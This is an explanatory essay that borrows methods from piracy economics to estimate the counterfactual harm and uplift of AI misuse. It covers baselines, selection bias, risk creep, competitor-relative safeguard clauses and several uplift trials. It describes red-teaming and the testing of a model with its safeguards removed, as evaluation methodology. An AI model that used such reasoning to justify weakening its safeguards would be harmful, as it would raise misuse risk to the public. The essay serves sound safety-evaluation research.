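# Estimating Counterfactual Harm from AI Misuse with Methods from Piracy Economics

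## The same missing comparison in piracy and in AI misuse

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes what people achieve at a task, relative to a stated comparison. The task is a step towards some harm, such as planning a cyberattack or working with a dangerous pathogen, and the participants are usually volunteers standing in for would-be wrongdoers. Developers and regulators want to know the size of this change, called uplift, because it helps them judge whether a model is safe to release.

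Economists have studied a similar question since file-sharing took off around 1999. Piracy-displacement studies estimate how many legal purchases are lost when people can copy music, films, books or software without paying. Many report a displacement rate, the number of legal purchases lost for each unauthorised copy. A rate of 1 means that every copy replaces a legal purchase, while a rate of 0 means that the copiers would not have bought anything anyway.

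Studies of piracy and of AI misuse both have to estimate a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without file-sharing or without the AI model. Nobody can observe whether a student who downloaded an album in 2003 would otherwise have bought it, or whether a fraudster who succeeded with a model's help would have succeeded without it. Researchers can at best find other people, places or times that stand in for the missing case. No published study appears to apply the economists' methods for doing this to AI misuse, so the parallels between the two fields are inferences, even where the findings within each field are solid.

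### The gross count

For years, the software industry left the counterfactual out of its estimates of piracy losses. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members included Microsoft and Apple, hired the market research firm IDC to estimate piracy worldwide. IDC estimated that people installed $80 billion of software in 2003 and paid for $51 billion of it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Group Piracy Costs Software Industry 29 Billion* (2004) reported the difference as the industry's loss.

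IDC did not count copies. It multiplied the number of computers that received software during the year by an average number of packages per computer, which gave the total installed. It divided the industry's revenue by an average price, which gave the number of packages people had paid for. Whatever remained after subtraction was pirated, and pirated packages as a share of all packages gave the piracy rate, r. In its report on 2007, BSA then gave a formula for the money, where M is the size of the legitimate market:

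> value of pirated software = M ÷ (1 − r) − M

If M is the value of the paid software market and r is the piracy rate, all installed software would have cost M ÷ (1 − r), and subtracting M leaves the unpaid part. In an example from BSA (2009), a country with a $150 million market and a piracy rate of 45% has software worth 150 ÷ 0.55, or about $273 million, on its computers. Subtracting the $150 million leaves $123 million, which BSA called the country's loss. The same method gave worldwide losses of $47.8 billion for 2007 and $53.0 billion for 2008.

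The formula leaves out what the users would have done otherwise. Its result is a loss only if all of them would have paid the going price, meaning a displacement rate of exactly 1. BSA granted in the 2007 report that not every pirated package would become a purchase if piracy fell. In the next year's report, it defended the one-for-one assumption by comparing countries. Turkey had a piracy rate of 64% and spent about $260 million on PC software, 12% of what it spent on hardware. If piracy fell to 54% and every copy avoided became a sale, Turkish software spending would rise to $332 million, still only 15% of hardware spending. Croatia, Lithuania, Poland and Greece, with piracy rates of 54% or higher, all spent more on software per dollar of hardware than Turkey did. BSA suggested that the one-for-one figure might even be too low, because vendors invest more where piracy is falling. It also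 reported a correlation of −0.82 across countries between the piracy rate and the ratio of software to hardware spending.

This is weak evidence. IDC calculated the piracy rate from legitimate sales and the number of computers, so a country that spends little on software per computer almost automatically gets a high piracy rate. BSA itself remarked in the 2007 report that the link would seem obvious, given the definition. Income is also a problem, because several studies cited in *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* point to it as the most important single influence on piracy rates. Croatians may outspend Turks for reasons unrelated to what Turkish copiers would do if they could no longer get copies.

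Even the count of pirated copies was uncertain. According to *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics*, the average published piracy rate jumped by more than two percentage points when BSA changed consultants in 2002–03, and its yearly decline then slowed from 2.0 points to 1.1. By 2007 the published average was just over 55%, compared with about 45% if the earlier trend had continued. Multiplying such a count by an assumed displacement rate compounds the errors in both.

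BSA later changed the label to "commercial value", which is a fair name for a gross count. BSA's *Methodology* for its 2017 survey calculates this value by multiplying unlicensed units by an average price.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, reviewed estimates of this kind in April 2010. Restating the findings to Congress three years later, its chief economist said that data on illicit trade are so scarce that analysts must assume a rate at which consumers substitute illicit goods for legitimate ones, and that such assumptions "can have enormous impacts on the resulting estimates" (Offutt, 2013, *Intellectual Property*). *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, highlighted the GAO's comments on the one-for-one assumption, which may hold for someone who pays full price for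 a counterfeit medicine believing it is real, but not for someone who knowingly buys a cheap copy of a film. Offutt also reported that research in specific industries suggested a sizeable problem, so an analyst who rejects the one-for-one figure is not justified in replacing it with zero.

The equivalent mistake with AI is to count a model's harmful answers and treat each one as harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, describe how close common practice comes to this. For one assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, Google asked experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Red-teamers, who try to draw dangerous output from a model, tend to stop as soon as the output appears. Their reports rarely include a baseline, which is the set of tools and help, such as web search, that a study assumes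 people would have without the model. Yet the companies' own commitments concern what a model adds to such a baseline. OpenAI, for instance, committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats.

Counting answers overstates the harm they cause for two reasons. Some answers lead to no harm because the person gives up, fails or never intended any. Some of the harms that follow other answers would have happened anyway.

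### Two formulas

For piracy, the correction takes one multiplication:

> lost sales = copies × displacement rate

If people make 10,000 unauthorised copies of an album and the displacement rate is 0.2, the label loses 2,000 sales, a fifth of what a one-for-one count would give. That rate is realistic for at least one time and place. *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020) cites work by Rob and Waldfogel, who used the difference between universities with fast and slow internet connections and found about one lost CD sale for every five downloads. Waldfogel later put the loss at between a sixth and a third of a song purchase per pirated song. A figure for students' music should not be applied to business software, but for illustration, a rate of 0.2 would reduce the $123 million loss in BSA's example to about $25 million.

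For misuse, the quantity of interest is counterfactual harm, the harm that occurs with the model and would not have occurred without it:

> counterfactual harm = harms completed with the model × (1 − would-have-succeeded-anyway share)

The would-have-succeeded-anyway share is the share of successes with the model that would also have happened without it. Suppose a model gives 5,000 harmful answers about fraud in a year and its users complete 40 frauds with its help. If 30 of those frauds would have succeeded with search engines, copied templates and advice from friends instead, the share is 0.75, and the counterfactual harm is 40 × (1 − 0.75) = 10 frauds. An analyst would have reported 5,000 by counting harmful answers, or 40 by counting AI-assisted frauds.

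The formula counts each harm either in full or not at all. A fraudster who would have stolen £1,000 unaided and steals £50,000 with the model falls into the "anyway" group, so the formula leaves out the £49,000 of added harm. Where a model makes harms larger as well as more frequent, the analyst has to compare the amount of harm with and without the model.

### Substitution points the other way

The displacement rate and 1 − the would-have-succeeded-anyway share both measure the fraction of a gross count that made a difference. However, they depend on opposite facts about substitution, and this is the easiest thing to get wrong when applying methods from one field to the other.

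A pirated copy costs the seller money only when it replaces a purchase. In AI misuse, by contrast, a model that replaces a library, a web forum or a knowledgeable acquaintance adds little harm, because the wrongdoer would have had help anyway. The alarming user is the one who had no other source of help. Vaccaro and colleagues propose an uplift ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. When people can do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny because the model has turned someone incapable into a viable threat.

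The two gross counts make opposite errors about substitution. Counting every copy as a lost sale assumes that each one replaced a purchase, while counting every harmful answer as harm caused assumes that none replaced help the user would have found elsewhere. An economist who habitually reads "high substitution" as bad news will therefore misread a misuse study, where it means that the AI added less harm.

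Substitutes also differ in quality, so a model can replace other help and still add something. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, collects evidence from political persuasion. Recent chatbots have a large measured effect compared with no message, a smaller one compared with static text, and an uncertain one compared with video advertisements. Tappin points out that the choice of comparison can change the sign of an effect as well as its size, just as a drug may beat a placebo but do worse than the existing treatment. Similarly, a wrongdoer who consults a mediocre model instead of an experienced accomplice might become less dangerous. Danaher and colleagues note a possible reversal in piracy too, since a copy may serve as a free sample or start talk that leads a friend to buy. Copying would then add sales, and the displacement rate would be negative.

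The available substitutes also change over time. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and its makers cannot recall them. Once a capable open-weight model is in circulation, wrongdoers could use it instead of the next model, so the next model may provide less uplift than it otherwise would have.

### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson gave the idea of counterfactual harm a formal definition in 2022. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the action not taken place. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity. Someone takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. Let ā be a default action for comparison, and let U measure how good an outcome is for the person affected.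 Written as a sum over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced, the harm is:

> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Given what actually happened, the same person might have had various outcomes under the default action. The harm is the probability-weighted sum of how much better off the person would have been in each of those outcomes, counting zero where they would have been no better off.

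The default action matters because "doing nothing" is often the wrong comparison. Richens and colleagues suggest that the natural default is a placebo for a medicine and standard practice for a negligent medical decision. In AI misuse, a is giving someone access to the model, ā is leaving that person with the baseline, and U is the welfare of the eventual victim. A dispute over the right baseline is then a dispute over ā, which data on the model cannot settle.

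When the harm either happens or does not, and every instance is equally bad, the expression reduces to the probability that a harm that occurred with the model would not have occurred under the default. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity. It equals 1 minus the would-have-succeeded-anyway share, so the misuse formula above is a special case of the formal definition.

The formal version also makes clear a difficulty that is hard to see in the simple formula. The probability of necessity concerns two outcomes for the same person, one with the model and one without, and no dataset contains both. Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients recover, so the two can't be distinguished by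 their recovery rates. But the second treatment kills patients who would have survived untreated, amounting to 10% of everyone who receives it, while the first kills no one.

An uplift study can run into the same problem. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed at a task with a model and 10 of 100 comparable people succeed without it. The risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, is 2. If the model never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded alone, then 10 of the 20 successes would have happened anyway, a share of 0.5. But models also mislead people. If the model caused all ten people who would have succeeded alone to fail, then none of the 20 successes would have happened anyway, and the share is 0. The results are consistent with both cases and with any share in between. In every case, the net change is ten extra successes per hundred people.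 Researchers can report that net change without further assumptions, but to report the share they have to assume something about how often the model makes people fail who would have succeeded alone.

### Who copies, and who uses the model

So far the success rate without the model has come from comparable people. But in ordinary data, people choose whether to copy an album or consult a model, and those who do differ from those who do not. Piracy researchers have seen this selection produce misleading results.

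Danaher, Smith and Telang (2014), in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, describe a survey by Helberger, Huygen and van Eijk of 1,500 media customers and pirates in the Netherlands. The survey found that the pirates bought as many CDs as everyone else, and the researchers concluded that downloading need not threaten sales. But people who love music both buy more and copy more, and the survey did not measure how much the pirates would have bought if they could not copy. In Zentner's similar data from 15,000 European consumers, the pirates bought more than the others. After correcting for taste in music, however, Zentner found that using file-sharing networks reduced the probability of buying music by 30%.

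Comparing people who download music with people who don't can make a harmful effect on sales look beneficial. In an invented example, a keen fan would buy 20 albums a year without file-sharing, but downloads some and buys 14. A casual listener never downloads and buys 5. Because the fan buys nine more albums than the casual listener, downloading appears to increase purchases, even though it reduced the fan's purchases by six.

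The parallel with AI misuse is an inference. A determined wrongdoer tries every available tool, including AI, and would succeed more often than a casual one even without it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 determined and 9,000 casual people, the determined succeed 30% of the time and the casual 1%, whether or not they use a particular model. If 80% of the determined and 20% of the casual use it, the 2,600 users have 258 successes (9.9%) and the 7,400 non-users have 132 (1.8%). Anyone comparing the two rates would conclude that the model increases success more than fivefold, even though it has no effect in this example.

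The hidden trait inflates the raw association in both fields. Keen consumers both copy and buy more, which makes a harmful activity look harmless. Similarly, determined offenders use AI more and succeed more often, so a model looks more dangerous than it is. The direction of the bias is less certain in misuse, because the most skilled offenders may avoid commercial models that keep records of their queries. If novices are the heavy users, a naive comparison would understate uplift.

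Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Worldwide recorded music sales fell by more than half in the ten years after Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, but Danaher and colleagues caution that changing tastes, recession or rival entertainment could explain some of the decline. A rise in cyberattacks after a new model's release could also have other causes.

The cleanest remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups differ on average only in what the researchers give them. The control arm does not get the model under study, and its success rate estimates the counterfactual. As of 2014, Danaher and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on piracy, which they attributed to cost and effort. Uplift researchers can run randomised trials, as the organisation Active Site did with novices in a biology laboratory.

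Economists used substitutes for randomisation. One is an instrument, something that affects sales only by changing how much people pirate. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used German school holidays, when students had more time to share files with Americans. Another is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes access for some people and not others, such as the closure of the file-hosting site Megaupload. Researchers often analyse such events by difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Results from these methods have moved economists far from the Dutch survey's conclusion. Of the 33 peer-reviewed papers that Danaher and colleagues found on piracy's effect on legal sales, 29 report significant harm.

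## Decide what the comparison group may use

People in a control arm work without the model under study, but the researcher decides whether they may search the web, use an older model, run an open-weight one or call an expert. More help usually raises the control arm's success rate, which lowers the measured uplift. Two well-run trials of the same model can produce different estimates only because the control arm had a rival's chatbot in one and a search engine in the other.

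### What people turn to instead

Piracy estimates depend on the available alternatives in the same way. The American television network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes, Apple's online store, in December 2007 and restored them in September 2008. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon, Smith and Telang (2010) used difference-in-differences to see where the viewers went, comparing NBC's programmes with those of other major networks, which were unaffected. After the removal, piracy of NBC's programmes on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, rose by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day. Sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon did not change.

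When NBC left iTunes in 2007, viewers who lost that option turned to piracy, though a researcher estimating the counterfactual at the time might well have expected them to buy the DVD. The removal also changed which sales piracy could displace. While NBC was on iTunes, someone who pirated an episode might otherwise have bought it there. After NBC left, piracy could no longer displace an iTunes sale, whatever the viewer's tastes.

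There were about twice as many extra pirated downloads as there had been iTunes purchases of the same programmes, so former customers replacing each purchase with one download can explain at most half of the increase. Perhaps people who learned to use BitTorrent for one programme went on to download others. When NBC returned to iTunes, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall was not statistically significant.

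Alternatives also change as new services appear. *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) estimated that every 137 additional Spotify streams replaced one track sale, and every 47 replaced one unpaid download. The music industry earned about $0.82 per sale and $0.007 per stream, so 137 streams brought in $0.96, roughly offsetting the lost sale. The students whom Rob and Waldfogel studied had no such service. Ten years later, a student who stopped pirating might have streamed the music instead of buying it. An economist who still counted only lost purchases would then find a low displacement rate and overlook the lost streaming payments.

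By the same reasoning, an uplift figure depends on both the model and everything else people could use at the time of the trial, so the result is incomplete without a list of the permitted tools.

### Five possible baselines

The right list depends on the decision that the study has to inform.

| The control arm may use | What the difference measures | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | What AI adds to ordinary research | Whether AI as a whole has raised the risk, and how much to invest in defences |
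| The developer's previous model | What the upgrade adds | Whether the safeguards on the last release are still enough |
| The best rival model | What this model adds to other companies' products | Whether releasing this model adds risk while the rival's stays on sale |
| The best open-weight model | What this model adds to tools that nobody can recall | Whether withholding this model would keep the capability out of reach |
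| Help from people | How far the model can replace an expert | Which wrongdoers to worry about, such as those with no expert contacts |

A control group that may use the internet but not AI, like the one in Active Site's trial, comes closest to measuring what AI as a whole adds. Such a group is becoming harder to run because search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. The comparison also cannot settle whether to release a particular model, because people could still use all the others if that one were withheld.

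A developer can easily supply its own previous model, but comparing against it may be a poor guide to real-world risk. A company that has fallen behind could record a large gain over its last model while giving wrongdoers nothing they could not already get from a competitor. The best rival model is a better guide while it stays available. But unless that model is open-weight, its owner can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, and the control arm then represents a situation that no longer exists.

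Researchers seldom give a control arm access to a human expert, but some compare a model's help with the help a person could give. Anthropic does this in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports the developer's tests of the model. Expert red-teamers rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant no uplift beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 1 meant help equivalent to a junior specialist's, 3 a knowledgeable specialist's, and 4 a world-leading expert's. The median score was 2, which meant the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. These scores are opinions about a counterfactual, since no group in the exercise worked with a specialist instead of the model.

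### Before AI and after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which type they use. The main problem it identifies is that under post-AI baselines every new model can look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it reaches that level.

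Even a pre-AI comparison group needs a definition. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so "2023 technology" could mean a search engine or a fairly capable chatbot.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described a similar choice between a fixed standard and one that moves with the market in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. A fixed standard is consistent, but it could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving standard avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up. At the time, Anthropic used both. It measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but its policy let it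 consider competitors when deciding which safeguards to require.

A made-up example shows how risk creep works. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who attempt a harmful task succeed with the internet alone. A developer then releases five models in turn, each of which multiplies the previous success rate by 1.4. The developer treats any multiplier below 1.5 as minor.

| Tools available | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Compared with the previous row | Compared with the internet alone |
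|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 20 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 28 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Model 2 | 39 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Model 3 | 55 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Model 4 | 77 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| Model 5 | 108 | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |

Every release passes the developer's test, but the ratios multiply, so after five releases more than five times as many people succeed (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4). The absolute increases also grow, from 8 additional successes per 1,000 attempts with the first model to 31 with the fifth.

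Both columns of ratios are correct, but they suit different decisions. If the developer withheld the fifth model and left the fourth on sale, 77 people per 1,000 would still succeed, so the release decision affects only the other 31. A government deciding whether to pay for better defences should look at the rise from 20 to 108. A developer can inform both decisions by reporting "1.4 times our previous model and 5.4 times the internet alone". It could also set a limit for each figure. A limit of 3 times the internet-only rate would have triggered a review of the fourth model.

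The second baseline also lets a smaller trial detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,400 people in each group to compare the fifth model with the fourth, but only about 120 in each group to compare the fifth model with the internet. If the researcher runs small trials that compare each new model only with the previous one, most of them will find no significant difference.

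### When a competitor has already released a similar model

Some developers have written a post-AI baseline into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework as of October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

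OpenAI's clause let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, let the company lower its required safeguards in a similar case on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Microsoft compared its models with existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compared its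 own with public research and tools such as internet search.

The case for these clauses is counterfactual. If wrongdoers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm, but they still cost money and may put the careful company at a disadvantage. Suppose a company's safeguards turn away 100 capable fraudsters. If 95 of them succeed with a rival's model instead, the share who would have succeeded anyway is 0.95 and the safeguards prevent five frauds. If only 60 succeed with the rival's model, the safeguards prevent 40.

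The argument therefore depends on how many people switch, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know this. Wrongdoers may not know that a more permissive model exists, or may find it hard to use, especially if they have to move from a commercial service to an open-weight model. They may also get more from two models together than from either alone, in which case the second release adds harm even if everyone already uses the first. Evidence from piracy gives the clauses some support, since blocking a single site can send its users to another. But the NBC viewers show that people do not always switch to the alternative an analyst expects.

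An uplift trial cannot fill this gap by itself. If researchers give the control group a rival's model, everyone in that group knows about it and can easily get access. Outside the trial, some wrongdoers would never have found it. The trial can show whether the two models are equally capable, but it will tend to understate what a release adds for people who would not have switched to the rival's model.

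Companies also have to judge their competitors' safeguards from the outside. Williams and colleagues point out that developers keep some safeguards confidential and struggle to measure even their own. A company under commercial pressure could easily overrate a rival's capabilities or underrate its safeguards, and either mistake would make it seem justified in relaxing its own safeguards. None of the frameworks explains how the company would make these assessments.

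Even with perfect information, such a clause lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer reduces the problem, but a company can keep that promise while steadily weakening its safeguards, as long as its competitor does the same.

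Under Meta's policy, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two equally capable models are available and either is enough to cause the scenario. Neither meets the test, because the scenario would still occur without it, although removing both would prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues give a parallel from liability law, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. A post-AI baseline lets each developer make the same argument about its own model, and only a comparison that removes all the models together prevents this.

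These clauses make the most sense for misuse of a widely known, easy-to-run open-weight model, where nearly everyone could switch. They make much less sense when the rival's model is obscure or its owner could still withdraw it. They hardly apply to accidents such as bad medical advice, because that harm grows with the number of people exposed, whatever competitors do.

### Anthropic's virology trial

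Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview included a trial with both kinds of baseline. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Six people had only the internet, ten had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Everyone had 16 hours of working time. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail.

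Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the new model's average was well above that. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with each model had two critical failures.

Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. This is consistent with the point above that the difference between one model and the next is harder to detect than the difference between AI and no AI. However, because the internet-only group had only six people, the size of even the larger difference is uncertain.

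An earlier trial shows how much the choice of older model can matter. In that trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group using the newer Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore improves on Opus 4.6 by 2.3 failures but on Opus 4.5 by only 1.3. The Opus 4.5 group probably did better because of chance and different conditions, since it could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. The earlier trial had its own internet-only group of eleven people, which helps protect its comparison from such differences in conditions. A developer that reuses an old control group to save money loses this protection.

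Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times without a human participant. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists working with the model, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone on this written task. Someone with less training might therefore get a document of similar quality, though Anthropic did not test this. With only the internet, that person would do worse than a biologist, so the uplift from the model would be larger. However, the trial measured only documents, and Anthropic stresses that carrying out even a perfect protocol would remain difficult.

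The participants used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The result therefore describes the uplift if the safeguards failed completely. Someone deciding whether to release the version with safeguards also needs to know how often those safeguards would fail.

### Later tests with less clear comparisons

Anthropic's list of tests for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, does not include the virology protocol trial. A chemistry exercise did have an internet-only control group, and non-experts with the model did significantly better. In the exercise that Anthropic considered its strongest sign of advanced biological capability, small teams with Mythos 5 planned a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. This suggests that the model can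 make up for missing expertise, but no team worked without the model.

In place of a control arm, graders estimated how long the teams' plans would have taken without AI tools. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5, compared with the 16 hours the teams had.

In September, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, again without an AI-free group. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. In an informal comparison with the previous Mythos model, biology red-teamers who had tested both rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or weaker than Mythos 5.

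The November card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), contains similar estimates. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same.

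The uplift estimates of 72.5 days in June and 15 days in November aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the wording of the counterfactual both changed. The graders imagined a world without AI tools in June, but only one without Mythos 5.2 in November. The November wording leaves open whether people could have used Opus 5.5 or a competitor's model. If they could, the November estimate has a post-AI baseline, while the June estimate has a pre-AI one. Graders and participants need to know exactly which tools to assume are unavailable.

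Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, agreed that the new model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk. He called the results a modest improvement, said "The frog continues to boil", and asked Anthropic to make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Repeating the same internet-only control arm for every release would at least show how much uplift had increased since the first one.

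### Comparing two models directly

AI-free control arms are also becoming harder to recruit for. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down by 20% in early 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. Significantly more developers declined to take part in the new experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably made the measured speed-up too low, presumably because those who gain most from AI are the most reluctant to give it up. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, also affected who took part.

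A misuse study could lose participants in the same way. If the people who are best at using AI stay away, the study will understate what skilled users can do with it.

In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids the problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone tried to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

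Nobody appears to have used this design to study misuse, but it would transfer easily. A researcher could randomly assign volunteers to use either the new model or the best open-weight one, give them all the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and record their progress throughout. This would measure how much time the new model saves compared with a tool that wrongdoers can already download. Because every volunteer gets an AI model, recruitment should be easier, and those in the control group have less reason to cheat.

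The task needs a score that rises gradually. METR could measure running time at any moment, but many harmful tasks end in either success or failure. If nobody in the older model's group succeeds, the newer model's group has no level to match. A graded checklist like the one in Anthropic's virology trial would help.

The design also has no pre-AI baseline, so a developer that used only this design would repeat the mistake of the five-model example. In principle, researchers can link the trials by including the newer model from each trial in the next one, then multiplying the ratios to compare the latest model with the first. But the errors multiply too, and the two Opus groups in Anthropic's trials show how easily different conditions can distort the result. A single trial with three groups, using the internet alone, the best open-weight model and the new model, would be more reliable. The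 internet-only group can be fairly small because the difference it is used to detect is the largest.

### How long a baseline lasts

A baseline that includes AI goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 9 November. Even within the Mythos line, "the previous model" therefore changed every two or three months. If a trial takes four months from recruitment to publication, its baseline could be out of date by the time the results are published.

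Open-weight models improve too, and they may catch up with closed models faster in some fields than in others. A researcher studying cyberattacks should therefore use a gap between open and closed models measured on cybersecurity tasks rather than on general benchmarks.

Until an open-weight model catches up, a new closed model gives wrongdoers a head start over what they could download. Its added harm relative to open-weight models is then roughly:

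> added harm = extra harms per month × months until an open-weight model catches up

Suppose a new model would lead to ten more frauds a month than the best open-weight model. If open-weight models take three months to catch up, the new model adds about 30 frauds, and if they take seven months, it adds about 70. These estimates assume that the difference stays at ten a month until then, and that the release does not help open-weight developers catch up sooner. If it does, a full account must also include the harm from comparable open-weight models arriving earlier.

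Once an open-weight model matches the closed model, the closed model adds little harm, but the frauds continue. The developer that published the weights has made the capability permanent. A developer about to release an open-weight model should therefore not rely on a comparison with a rival's closed model, even an equally capable one, because the rival can still tighten its model's safeguards or withdraw it.

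An internet-only result stays useful for longer because its baseline is fixed, although researchers have to repeat it when the task or the participants change. When they compare a closed model with the best open-weight model, they should name the open-weight model and give the date, because a closed model that triples the success rate in December might add nothing to what people can download by the following summer.

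## Run a randomised trial

Once researchers have chosen a baseline, the most direct way to estimate uplift is a randomised trial. The largest public one in a real biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves five laboratory tasks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

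Three of the tasks together simulate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, although nobody in the trial handled a dangerous pathogen. In the AI arm, 5.2% of participants completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet arm. The trial is too small to show that the models were useless. How much any trial can show depends on choices its designers make before it starts.

### Whom to recruit

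For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. The experts warned that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers differ from real ones in their motives, incentives and constraints, and that policymakers can easily forget this when they read the results.

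Active Site advertised for participants around Boston and accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates and half studied a biological science. They were used to learning technical material and were free for 20 hours a week, so they would probably do better with the internet alone than a typical member of the public. They may also be better at using AI, so it is harder to guess whether they gain less from it.

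A trial of novices also doesn't show how much a model helps someone with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and notes that the size of the effect may depend on what users already know. To measure the effect on trained biologists, a researcher has to recruit them, as Anthropic did for its virology trial.

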